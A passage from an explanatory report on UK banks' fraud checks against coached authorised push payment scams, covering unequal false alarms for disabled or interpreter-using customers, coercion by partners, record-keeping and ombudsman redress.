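Both customers gave false answers. The difference is that NatWest had told Miss S exactly how the scam worked, while Zempler had shown the director routine messages during a convincing call. A bank therefore has to give a customer a clear explanation before it can later rely on her answers.

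### Customers who may face more mistakes

Documented cases show some unequal treatment of customers. Miss D's visual impairment made it hard for her to use the bank's automated phone line. One bank told Frontier Economics that it focuses its checks on customers it thinks likely to be scammed, including older people with large balances who are "not very tech savvy". These customers may get better protection, but they will also get more of the false alarms. A consumer organisation described the effect of account freezes on a victim who could hardly leave home and relied on online banking.

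For people with strong accents, speech or hearing impairments or anxiety, and for those who use an interpreter, these sources document no comparable cases. The risk is plausible because of how staff and software look for coaching:

| Customer | How the bank might wrongly suspect coaching | How it might miss a real scam |
|---|---|---|
| Has an accent the software transcribes badly | Garbled answers seem inconsistent | The transcript loses the words that reveal the scam |
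| Has a speech impairment | Long pauses sound like waiting for instructions | Staff learn to ignore all her pauses |
| Is hard of hearing | She asks for questions again or gives an answer that doesn't fit | She mishears the warning |
| Has anxiety | She sounds stressed | Staff put her fear of a fraudster down to her anxiety |
| Uses an interpreter | The software detects a second voice | The "interpreter" is the person coaching her |

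An overall error rate can hide this. In another invented example, software analyses calls from 100,000 honest customers and wrongly flags 1,000 of them, or 1%. If 5,000 of the callers (5%) use an interpreter and the software wrongly flags 6% of them, they account for 300 of the false alarms (30%). The error rate for everyone else is about 0.7%.

Neither Westpac nor Lloyds has published separate error rates for these groups. Before using such software, a bank could test it on enough honest customers from each group to compare how often it flags them. The bank should also compare how many real scams the software misses in each group, because making it less suspicious of one group would leave that group less protected.

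The claims process may add to the disadvantage. Among firms that refused refunds for lack of caution, the most common reason was that the customer had not answered the bank's requests for information. Frontier Economics didn't break these refusals down by disability or language, but someone who struggles with phone calls or written English could easily miss a deadline that others would meet.

### When the person giving instructions is at home

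A partner or relative can also tell a customer what to pay and what to say. None of the cases above involves this, so what follows describes a plausible risk. Unlike the victim of an ordinary scam, the customer may know where the money is going and be afraid to refuse.

A call from the bank could make things worse for a customer whose partner controls her. If he is listening, she can't safely say whether someone is pressuring her. He may blame her for the hold on the payment, and if he checks her phone, he could read a text message explaining the bank's suspicions. Monzo's option to have a relative approve large transfers would give him more control if he were that relative.

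The call should begin with a yes-or-no question about whether the customer can talk privately. If she can't, the employee could give an ordinary reason for ending the call and let her choose a safer time or place. She could go to a branch, as long as staff speak to her alone. The Banking Protocol is meant partly for customers whom someone nearby may be coercing. Staff also should not tell a joint account holder what she has said.

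A customer in this position may have no claim under the reimbursement requirement. If she sent the money to the person she intended, for the purpose she understood, the payment probably isn't an APP scam, however frightened she was. A detector that recognises only known types of fraud may also fail to flag the payment.

### Records, a person to talk to and redress

In the Zempler case, the bank couldn't prove that the director had seen its first two warnings, or how he had answered when asked in the app whether someone on the phone was telling him to pay. The ombudsman assumed that he had seen the warnings and answered "no", since the fraudster was guiding him. Poor records can therefore also count against a customer who remembers little of what happened.

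Besides the basic details of each hold, which the Financial Conduct Authority already expects banks to record, a bank should keep the following to settle disputes and measure errors:

- the signals that led it to stop the payment, including any call signal, and the version of the software that assessed them
- the exact wording of each warning, when it appeared and what the customer selected
- recordings of its calls, with any advice that AI gave the employee
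- the name of the person who released or refused the payment, and why
- any adjustment the customer needs, and any safe way to contact her
- whether she later reported a scam, with a check at least 13 months after the payment

The last item would stop banks from counting every released payment as genuine. Records about disability or abuse need strict access controls, because a note that appears in joint account correspondence could put someone in danger.

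NatWest released Miss D's payment only after four calls. A message about a blocked payment should put the customer straight through to someone who can decide whether to release it, without a keypad menu or a second queue, and should offer another route for people who can't use the phone. While the bank investigates, it should block no more of the account than it has to, because customers can wait more easily if they can still buy food and pay their rent.

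A customer can complain to the bank about a false alarm or a refused refund. If the bank rejects the complaint, it should tell her in its letter how to reach the Ombudsman, which is free to use. An investigator there first gives an opinion. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman makes a final decision, which the customer can accept or reject.

Getting a final decision from an ombudsman can take more than a year from the date of the payment, as it did for Miss D and the Zempler director. The director's company was due 8% annual interest on its refund, counted from the day Zempler refused the claim. The couple in the Channel Islands almost didn't go to an ombudsman. CIFO found that their bank's letter had not mentioned that option, so they thought they could only hire a lawyer.
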